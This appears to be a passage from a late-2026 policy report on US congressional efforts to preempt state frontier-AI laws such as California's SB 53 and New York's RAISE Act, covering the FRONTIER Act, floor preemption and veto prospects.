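Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a narrower version in June 2026. It would have placed federal duties on large developers and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban would probably have suspended most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

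The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which cover most of what the two state laws require. The bill's effect on those laws would depend largely on the word "new", since California and New York could argue that duties already in force are not new.

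Trahan is now rewriting the bill. An outline she released on 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. For example, a seven-day federal deadline for reporting an incident would replace California's 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. It is less clear what would happen to a state law that is stricter than federal law on one point and weaker on another, or who would compare the two. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

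Industry and state legislators disagree about what pre-emption should achieve. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wants one standard that companies can follow in every state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce his bill on safety protocols and incident reports, objects to any three-year bar. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in Washington (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

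Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed, known as floor pre-emption, has better prospects in the House, but President Trump could veto it. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. Such a bill would also keep the 10^26-operation compute threshold, so the largest developers would probably remain a small group under federal law too.
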